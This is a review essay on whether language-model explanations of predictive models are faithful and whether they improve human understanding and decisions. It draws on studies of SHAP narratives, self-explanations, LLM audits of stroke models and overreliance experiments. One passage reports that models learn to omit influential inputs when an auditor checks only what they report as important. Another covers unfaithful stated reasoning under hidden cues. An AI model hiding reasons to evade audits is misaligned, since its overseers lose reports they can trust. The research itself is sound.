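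They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal numbers. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had opened the text, carried the change across a bridge, and made the ordinary model much more likely to close with the other type. For a narrow subject such as deception, this might take far less compute than making a frontier model sparse. The ordinary model would keep all its abilities, but the sparse model would be a surrogate, so its circuits would explain the ordinary model only as well as the bridges translate between the two.

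## Whether the generated words are true of the model

A transparent model gives a language model the correct numbers to describe, but the language model can still misreport them. With an opaque model, the numbers may also be wrong. When a language model explains its own answer, it usually has no numbers to report.

### Misreported contributions

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often language models misreport contributions given in their prompts. They trained random forests on four datasets: German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and American law students. From each dataset they picked 100 people with unfavourable predictions, and five language models wrote each person an explanation. The prompt contained the person's details, the three inputs with the largest SHAP contributions, and the signs of those contributions.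 A sixth language model then extracted the claims from the explanations, and the researchers compared them with the prompt, much as He and Martens did. In a hand check of 100 narratives, 94 of the extractions were fully correct.

The table shows the percentage of claims that were right.

| Language model | Input's value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
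| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Each narrative covers three inputs, so GPT-4o mini made almost one sign error per narrative. In 86% of all sign errors, the language model presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The false sentence about the loan applicant's two years in the job is an example. The two small models (the last two in the table) made this error on more than half of the favourable facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3%.

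Some of these errors came from the language model's prior associations. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Accuracy was similarly lower for younger employees. When the researchers relabelled them as older and kept their other details the same, accuracy hardly changed (34% before and 32% after), so the errors came from the experience figure, not the age label.

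The language models made other errors when none of the top three inputs justified the decision to assign remedial classes. For a third of the pupils, all three pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then presented good facts as risks, writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to pupils who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also blamed poor health for some pupils' results, although the prompt stated that the random forest had not used health.

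Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made so few errors that no group was measurably worse off, but accurate narratives can still give some people less explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones that race or another protected characteristic had played no part in the decision. The narratives were limited to 250 words, and those for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the inputs outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, compared with 28% when it did not.

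All these figures measure how well language models copy a table. A GAM's contributions look the same in a prompt as SHAP's, so there is no obvious reason a language model would copy them more accurately. The GAM's advantage is that its table describes the model exactly, whereas SHAP's may misdescribe the forest.

### A direct comparison

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) compared narratives about transparent and opaque models. They forecast a French household's weekly electricity use with three opaque models and with SARIMAX, a traditional formula that combines recent values, recent errors and the season. Three language models explained the forecasts to a lay reader, and two language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The prompts for SARIMAX included all its coefficients, whereas the prompts for the opaque models in the matching comparison contained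 no contributions.

The narratives about SARIMAX scored 4.47 for accuracy, and those about the opaque models scored between 4.46 and 4.51. The SARIMAX narratives scored lowest for usefulness to lay readers, at 4.04, compared with 4.61 for the highest-scoring opaque model. Lukassen and colleagues call this an "interpretability paradox".

The accuracy scores are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers told the judges to assess only how well a narrative represented the information in its prompt. A narrative about an opaque model could therefore score 5 without giving any correct reason for the forecast. The low score for lay readers is more informative. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that SARIMAX's coefficients, which refer to past values and past errors, are harder to put into plain words than statements like "last week's usage added 12 units". If so, the result may not apply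 to GAMs, whose terms already have that form.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to ratings in general, whether by people or by language models, because ratings can't show whether an explanation matches an opaque model. This weakness affects *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), which had a language model rate explanations on eight qualities, including faithfulness, and found that its ratings correlated with people's at 0.69.

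### Tests of self-explanations

A language model that makes the decision itself has no table of contributions to copy. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models classify financial records and say whether each input had raised or lowered the result. Some answers contradicted the SHAP values calculated for the same models. Asking one model for reasons as well raised its agreement with SHAP only from 50% to 57%. The mismatch probably arose because the models judged an input's effect from its name, as the small narrators seem to have done with work experience.

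Earlier studies also gave reason to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hidden cues that biased a language model's answers and found that its stated reasoning often didn't mention them. The black squares and hints described earlier are later versions of this test. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to make a small edit to a text that would reverse their own answer, and then showed them the edited text in a new conversation. The explanation passed if the answer reversed. They also asked models to list or black out the words that an answer depended on. For judging whether a film review was positive, the most faithful explanations were the edits for Llama 2, the lists for Mistral and the blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. Nobody could have predicted which kind would be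 most faithful for each model, so the researchers advised against trusting self-explanations in general.

Newer models rarely fall for planted cues, so such tests now reveal little about them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study from February, measured how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's other answers:

1. A language model answers a question about a real record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
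2. The researchers find another real record that differs in at most two details.
3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer for the new record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers for the new record, which shows whether each guess was right.

The raw gain is the predictor's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers also calculate

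normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the raw gain is 10 points and the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of records, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The average normalised gain was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

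Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, in 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not intervening, but the model chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't come from the model's own workings, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

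| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the difference is consistent across all five families. But another model's explanation gave about 90% of the benefit, so any capable model that knew the answer could have provided most of what the predictors gained. Similarly, the credit-card explanation helps readers predict a loan model that ignores credit cards.

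Better evidence of self-knowledge comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the true reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each making a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. They assigned each character random weights, from −100 to 100, for five features such as ceiling height, and the character chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained GPT-4o on these choices without showing it the weights. They then had it make new choices, used those to estimate the weights it was applying, and asked it in separate conversations to state them.

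The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, so general knowledge about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. GPT-4o's reports of how it made these choices were therefore partly accurate, though far less exact than the five weights a linear model prints.

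A model's criticism of its own reasoning is a poor sign that it understands that reasoning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could match answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. The researchers then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their reasoning. The model that described its own stereotyping most fluently also relied on stereotypes the most. The models gave these explanations after learning of their mistakes, so the result is weaker evidence about explanations that accompany an answer.

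### Whether such tests can work

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that self-explanations are "questionably faithful" and that the usual tests cannot determine whether they are faithful. It gives three reasons for doubt. A language model generates its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without access to a record of that process. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Models also tend to produce what people want to hear, even when the answer is wrong.

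Their objections to the tests concern perturbation, in which researchers alter the input and see whether the output changes:

- A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be chance.
- Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model.
- A model may ignore the altered text and answer from general knowledge. Deleting words can also make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

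The study by Mayne and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Its altered inputs are real records in normal sentences, and its results held when the researchers reworded the prompts. To measure the effect of chance, they ran two models repeatedly and calculated the highest score a perfect predictor could get. For Qwen3-32B, this limit was a normalised gain of 78%, and the explanations achieved 36%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study but do not discuss simulatability, because they say it derives from faithfulness and plausibility.

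The objection about ignored text is weaker than it looks because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out, an explanation that certain words decided a model's answer is probably false if the model gives the same answer without them. Their doubt that models can access their past processing is also too strong as a general rule, since GPT-4o reported its new weights without seeing its choices.

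Other parts of their case still hold. Average gains do not show that any particular explanation is true, and Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure cannot guarantee safety in the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that existing tests may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A user could rely on that consistency to predict the model's next answer and still not know what caused the current one.

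Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to weigh. A doctor can do this because the quality of the evidence for a diagnosis doesn't depend on what the model computed. This approach is much less useful to someone who was refused a loan and needs to know what the lender's model did.

### Choosing which claims to check

Tests of this kind also cost money, because each one requires running the model again. One way to save money is to check mainly the inputs that the model reports as important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this rewards the model for not reporting inputs as important.

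Suppose changing one input would reverse a model's answer half the time, so the input's true influence is 0.5. The auditor estimates that influence from three trials and penalises the model by the squared difference between its report and the estimate. Three trials give a noisy estimate, so even an honest report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083 when the auditor checks it. If the model reports 0, the auditor never checks that input and there is no penalty. If the auditor instead chooses inputs without looking at the report, the average penalty for reporting 0 is 0.333 when that input is checked, four times the penalty for reporting 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that honest reporting is again the model's best strategy if the auditor reserves even part of the budget for such checks.

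Language models followed these incentives when the researchers spelled out the payoffs. This matters for anyone who trains a model to pass an audit, but it does not show that models hide reasons of their own accord.

The loan GAM avoids the problem entirely, because a program can check every claim and omission against its table at almost no cost.

### An audit of stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (November 2026) tested how well a language model can describe a predictor that it can only query. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each of 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients: logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network. One model of each kind predicted death within six months, and another predicted death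 or dependency.

From each of these eight models they made three flawed copies, which gave 32 models in all. Each copy had one flaw:

- Under-prediction: the model's log-odds were 1.0 too low for a certain subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom. This would turn a risk of 43% into 21%.
- Reversal: a known risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, had the opposite of its usual effect.
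- Implausible step: the log-odds jumped up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could send invented patients to a model and receive its predictions. It could not see the model's internals and was not told which models had a planted flaw. It audited each model three times, typically in about 16 minutes. Every audit had to include a surrogate, an equation that adds up straight-line effects, effects that begin at a certain point, and products of two inputs. It also had to list the model's problems and any relationships that doctors would not expect. A program judged the answers by rules Liu and Yang had set beforehand.

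The table shows how closely the surrogates matched the models. R² is calculated like the FVE above, so 1 means a perfect match. The last column is the average error in log-odds.

| Audited model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst's equation | Average error, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| EBM | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
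| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |

For a patient whose true estimate is 43%, an error of 0.269 could give 49%, while an error of 0.010 would change the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The two transparent kinds of model were therefore easier to describe, even though the auditor never saw their terms. Part of this advantage comes from the required form of the surrogate, which suits models that add up separate effects, and the logistic regression was already an equation of nearly the same type.

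GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%, and listed it first in all but one of those. The three misses were all of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. That flaw was in a logistic regression, but the model's readable form didn't help because GPT-6 Astra could not read it. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. But they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for, and gave it a list of the known risk factors. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show whether it would notice a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

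### Why most of the reported problems failed

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports against the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed. They had expected at most 10% to fail.

Most of the failures were not inventions. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. Liu and Yang later sorted the failed reports by what the models really did:

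| What the model did | Failed reports |
|---|---|
| Behaved as reported, but by less than 0.25 | 412 |
| Behaved as reported for at least 5% of patients | 79 |
| Neither | 164 |

Nearly all of the 412 described small steps in the curves of the boosted trees and EBMs, which are made up of steps. The median step was 0.15, enough to move an estimate from 43% to 46%. The auditor described these steps accurately but was wrong to present them as problems a doctor would want corrected. The 164 reports in the bottom row, 15% of those checked, are the most likely to be confabulated, though some may be true of a single kind of patient that the auditor invented.

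Audits of the EBMs produced an average of 22.5 reports each, compared with 4.1 for the neural networks and 1.5 for the logistic regressions, even though the neural networks were harder to describe. Someone with an EBM's curves could see all of its steps, and how small most of them are, without an audit.

### True of the model but not of patients

A description can be faithful to a model that has learned something false. In the eight models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships that were not on a list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each relationship on patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for the other inputs. Of the 601, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs and all 17 of the established factors they tested.

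A conventional statistical scan of the training data proposed 101 relationships, of which 28% held. That comparison favours the scan because it listed only its strongest candidates. After Liu and Yang discarded the relationships that failed a test on the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's remaining relationships held, compared with 30% of the scan's. Some of the rejected relationships may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients.

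This is a reason to be cautious about the surprises that GPT-4 found in the pneumonia EBM. Liu and Yang pooled the results for all four kinds of model, so the results do not show whether surprises from EBMs are more reliable than those from the other three. But a transparent model learns noise too, and an accurate description of its curves will include that noise.

### What query access can replace

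The audit weakens one argument for transparency, because outsiders who can query a model freely can learn a great deal about it even if its owner keeps the formula secret. ProPublica had only the scores that COMPAS had given to real defendants. If its reporters had been able to submit data for invented defendants, they could have tested the effect of age directly.

Access to an opaque model's weights adds little to this. For the two neural networks without planted flaws, the average R² was 0.951 when the auditor also had the weights and 0.947 when it did not. *Computation, not weight access*, an earlier study by the same pair (Liu and Yang, 2026), used artificial networks with known contents. When GPT-6 Astra had to read the weights without running calculations, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. When it could run calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts,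 on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did as well with queries alone as with the weights.

However, seeing a neural network's weights is very different from seeing an EBM's curves, which a person can read. Neither study gave the auditor those curves, so neither compares reading a model with only querying it. The stroke models' AUCs also gave no reason to choose an opaque model, since all eight were between 0.789 and 0.794 and the transparent kinds were at the top of that range.

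The R² values also apply only to the equations. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that no clinician could understand one at a glance. Each audit included a short written explanation, but nobody scored it. An explanation that mentioned five of the 128 terms could be much less faithful to the model than the equation, or could get a sign wrong, as the small narrators did.

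### An experiment to settle the question

None of these studies changes the transparency of the predictor while keeping everything else about the explanation the same. A better experiment would train a GAM and an opaque model on the same records and choose a pair that predict about equally well. One language model would then write explanations of at most 250 words in four conditions:

1. It receives the GAM's own contributions.
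2. It receives SHAP contributions for the opaque model.
3. It can only query the GAM.
4. It can only query the opaque model.

A fifth set would come from a language model trained on choices with known weights, as in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. This model would both make the predictions and explain them.

The researchers would test each explanation's claims against the predictive model rather than the table in the prompt. For each claim, they would change the input as the claim implies and rerun the model. They would choose some inputs at random, so that an explanation could not score well by leaving things out, and include plenty of cases in which a favourable fact sounds unfavourable. Evaluators who did not know an explanation's source would also use it to guess the model's answers for similar real records, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

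If explanations written from the GAM's contributions were correct more often than those written from SHAP's, that would show that exact numbers make the explanations more accurate. If the GAM also did better when the narrator could only query the model, the GAM's simpler behaviour would explain part of its advantage. If all four conditions scored about the same, the case for a transparent model would depend on how easily people can catch the remaining errors.

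## Whether people understand and decide better

A loan officer can catch a false sentence only if they compare it with the GAM's table and notice the mismatch. Experiments on readers measure three things. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a model. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions about the model or predict its outputs. Decision quality is how often people are right when they use the model, including in cases where the model is wrong. An officer might feel that they understand the loan GAM, know exactly how much missed payments add to its score, and still approve the wrong applicants.

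### Showing people the formula

The largest experiments on transparency alone involved no generated text. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in the two-input version starts with a constant and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions for them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

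In the first of four experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's output, so by that test they understood it better, but they did not make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its formula hidden, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

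The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced the apartment far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and did not account for the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

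In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again. With it, they did not differ significantly from those who didn't see the formula, and estimates improved overall. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. Another possible cause is that people who had correctly guessed the model's high price then stuck too close to that guess. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so distraction is the better explanation.

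Rudin expects readers of a transparent model to notice what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge in COMPAS. In the apartment study, many people missed the omission even though it was visible. One short, true sentence helped them more than the formula did. However, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a working system would have to detect them itself.

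The formula did help the researchers, who used its large coefficient for bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. This would have been harder with an opaque model. Transparency may therefore matter more to someone who examines a model at length than to someone who uses it for one case after another. The participants were also laypeople using a single model, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

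### A chat assistant for a flawed EBM

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a transparent model combined with generated text. Like TalkToEBM, the study's assistant answers questions about an explainable boosting machine (EBM). This EBM uses the weather, season and time of day to predict how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so some of its curves are implausible. For example, it predicts more rentals in high winds.

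The experiment had 42 participants, all with some experience of making decisions at work, who spent an average of 74 minutes on it. It went as follows:

1. Everyone practised on 16 cases, seeing the EBM's curves and prediction, entering their own prediction and then learning the true number. The EBM did well on eight of the cases and badly on the other eight.
2. During practice, one group could ask the chat assistant questions. The other could read fixed written guidance on how to interpret the curves.
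3. Everyone then predicted rentals for new cases, without assistance or feedback, for a cash bonus.
4. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the EBM behaves and eight about where it goes wrong.

Participants beat the model. Their average error was 99.3 rentals, compared with 120.6 for the EBM. The form of help made no measurable difference.

| Measure | Chat assistant | Written guidance | Random guessing |
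|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | |
| Correct on how the EBM behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Correct on where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |

The gap between participants and the EBM was about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even in a study this small. The comparison between the two kinds of help is much less precise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better for the chat group to about 15 worse. An advantage of 10 rentals would be nearly half of participants' gain over the model, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit from chat. Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result, because the observed difference is small. But with only about 21 people in each group, a small observed difference is weak evidence that the true difference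 is small.

The study also can't show that either kind of help was useful, because every group received one. Participants got feedback on every practice case, and most people already know that cyclists dislike wind. They succeeded only a third of the time in finding the regions where the EBM goes wrong, so some probably used common sense to correct its predictions without knowing where its faults were. Half of the practice predictions were bad, which may have taught people to distrust the model in general.

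In the conference version of their paper, Kruschel and colleagues plan a full study that would vary whether people see the curves, whether they get feedback, and what help they have (chat, written guidance or none). It would also add an opaque model and a more realistic error rate. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Other direct evidence is even more limited. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares a chat assistant with a dashboard for a decision tree, but only five of its ten participants completed the study properly.

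### Chat and overreliance

Larger experiments have tested chat about model explanations without making the model itself transparent to users. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person decided on ten applications, saw an AI system's advice and then decided again. The system was right 70% of the time.

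One group received no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and what-if questions. Three other groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chat had fixed buttons, the second also steered people towards the factors behind their first decision, and in the third GPT-4 answered questions in free text.

According to the abstract, chat can improve understanding and trust, but the tests give little support for this. Neither how well people felt they understood the system nor any of three measures of trust differed significantly between the dashboard and the two button-based chats. On one of the trust measures, people given the dashboard or either button-based chat did rate the system as more predictable than people given no explanations.

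In a study by He et al., people who used the GPT-4 chat scored significantly lower on a test of understanding than people who used the dashboard or either of the other chats. But the test was flawed. The researchers asked people which three factors had most influenced their own decision and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking for the AI system, so someone who understood the system but disagreed with it would get a low score.

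Their results on reliance are clearer. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong and could have been rejected. To measure it, He and colleagues counted how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. They also counted how often people switched from a wrong first answer when the advice was right.

| Group | Kept a right answer | Switched to right advice | Final accuracy |
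|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chat with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chat with steering | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people give up right answers more often, and the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. Each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, so individual scores are rough, but the drop from 57% to 11% is large. People with explanations also switched to right advice more often, though the increase was significant only for the chat with buttons. These two effects largely offset each other, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group was less accurate than the AI system alone. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the group without explanations.

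Grimm, Rubart and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations* that explanations presented by a language model helped people assess possible misinformation faster without causing overreliance. Participants rarely used the chat function, however, so the benefit probably came from the other ways the system presented information.

Some evidence from tests of understanding also favours dialogue. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) had people predict a model's behaviour on new examples, and Kruschel and colleagues cite it among the early evidence that conversation improves understanding. In *SimXAI* (2026), people gave more correct answers in 30 sessions when TalkToModel, a program that answers questions about a model, had a better conversational layer. This shows that people could get facts out of the program, but not that they would remember those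 facts or make better decisions with them.

### Feeling that one understands

Generated text most consistently affects how people feel. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explain model predictions, each once alone and once with a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts included a SHAP plot, a set of curves for bike rentals and a heatmap over a circuit board. After each one, participants rated their understanding of how the model works and their trust in its prediction on a scale from 1 to 5.

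The descriptions raised people's sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were largest among people who rarely used explanation tools. Nearly all of the increase in trust was associated with the increased sense of understanding. An earlier trial with GPT-4o and 63 other participants gave similar results.

Truss and colleagues did not test what participants understood or ask them to make decisions. They accept that the text may have helped people understand the chart better, or may only have sounded logical enough to make them think they understood it.

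The wording of the descriptions is another reason for caution. The researchers prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so it wrote in its description of the circuit-board heatmap that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This could reasonably lead a reader to trust the system more without understanding the chart any better. The circuit-board scenario also had the largest gain in felt understanding.

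Psychologists call one version of this problem the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it by asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then had the participants write step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because trying to write the explanations had exposed the gaps. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures.

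Chromik and colleagues found the same effect with explanations of AI in 2021. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, participants consistently felt they understood less once the researchers asked them to apply their understanding. Similarly, a loan applicant who reads "Missed payments raised the estimate most" could feel they understand the decision until someone asks what the estimate would be with one fewer missed payment.

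A chat assistant could also strengthen the illusion because, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Someone who can ask the assistant about any curve may feel that they already understand the curves. He et al. blame the illusion for the overreliance in their experiment, but they did not measure the illusion directly, as they could have by having people rate their understanding before and after a test.

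The same survey also reports a study in which explanations that exposed a model's workings improved people's tested understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood it. A designer who relied on ratings could therefore drop the explanation that taught people more. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports that people identifying fake reviews preferred a language model's explanations to highlighted words and rated them better for understanding, trust and help with decisions, but these are all opinions about the explanations. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested people's understanding of what a system that answers questions about images could do. Participants had trouble using written explanations to work out even a simple limitation.

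The heartbeat rules tested by Martí-Pérez and colleagues fit this pattern, since they raised participants' confidence much more than their accuracy.

### Language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models as the participants instead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) used only language models to test whether well-written narratives help with decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about an opaque model's forecasts of a household's electricity use, then made 2,730 judgments with or without the narratives.

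The researchers chose a set-up whose narratives had scored highly in their earlier study of 660 explanations. In that study, Lukassen and colleagues also found that giving language models SHAP or similar contributions barely improved the ratings, because the models could write a coherent explanation from the context alone.

The table shows how often the judges in the new experiments were right with and without the narrative. They had the SHAP values in both conditions of every comparison, and nearly always had the forecasting model's average errors too.

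| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a changed input alters the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise, so modest benefits remain possible.

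The placebo was a narrative about a different week. Judges who received it were right 45.8% of the time, and their confidence averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for judges given the correct narrative and 3.81 for those given none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content. Their evidence is narrower than they suggest in their summary. In this experiment, the correct narrative raised confidence significantly, but the placebo's effect fell just short of significance. In the other four experiments, adding a narrative to the same data did not clearly raise confidence.

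The last row shows the most worrying result. The researchers changed past electricity use to values that made no sense for the season, and the judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. Narratives made them more likely to answer "reliable" for both normal and corrupted data. This raised their accuracy slightly on normal data, from 95.0% to 98.3%, and halved it on corrupted data. The narratives described the SHAP values for the corrupted data as if nothing were wrong. A faithful account of a model's calculation can therefore hide errors in the input data, and the same could happen with a GAM.

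It is uncertain how far such results apply to people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated five human studies of explanations with 14 language models in place of the participants. The explanations tended to rank in the same order as they had with people, although the researchers do not expect the scores to match. Suppose people reach the right answer 64% of the time with one explanation and 59% with another. If a language model scores 10 points higher than people with the first and 12 points higher with the second, it gets 74% and 71%, and the order holds. If it scores 20 points higher with the second, it gets 79%, and the order reverses. Small differences between explanations, like most of those in the table above, are therefore the least likely to carry over to people.

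*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested generated explanations on the task of telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. A language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time when given ordinary generated explanations, while people given such explanations did little better than chance. The researchers suggest that the language model could already recognise AI writing.

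They then trained a language model to write explanations by rewarding correct decisions instead of good prose. People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time. Accuracy was 55.2% with explanations from training based on language models' decisions, and 63.8% when the training was based on people's decisions. This is some of the best evidence that generated explanations can improve human decisions. However, the explanations may have worked partly by steering readers towards correct answers that the language model could already produce, so the higher accuracy does not establish that people understood better.

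### Crossing transparency with words

None of these experiments varies both the transparency of the model and the presence of generated text while scoring people's decisions. The simplest version would use one EBM with realistic faults and four groups of people:

| | No text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Curves hidden | prediction only | prediction and text |
| Curves shown | prediction and curves | prediction, curves and text |

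As in the apartment experiments, every group would see the same cases, and every group with a model would see the same predictions. Both text groups would read the same narratives, written from the EBM's contributions, so they would differ only in whether they saw the curves. A fifth group would decide without any model. A sixth would read narratives about the wrong cases, to separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of having a text at all.

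An opaque model's explanations may be wrong in ways that an EBM's need not be, so hiding an EBM's curves does not fully simulate an opaque model. A second experiment would therefore add an opaque model with SHAP narratives, using only cases where the two models make nearly the same prediction.

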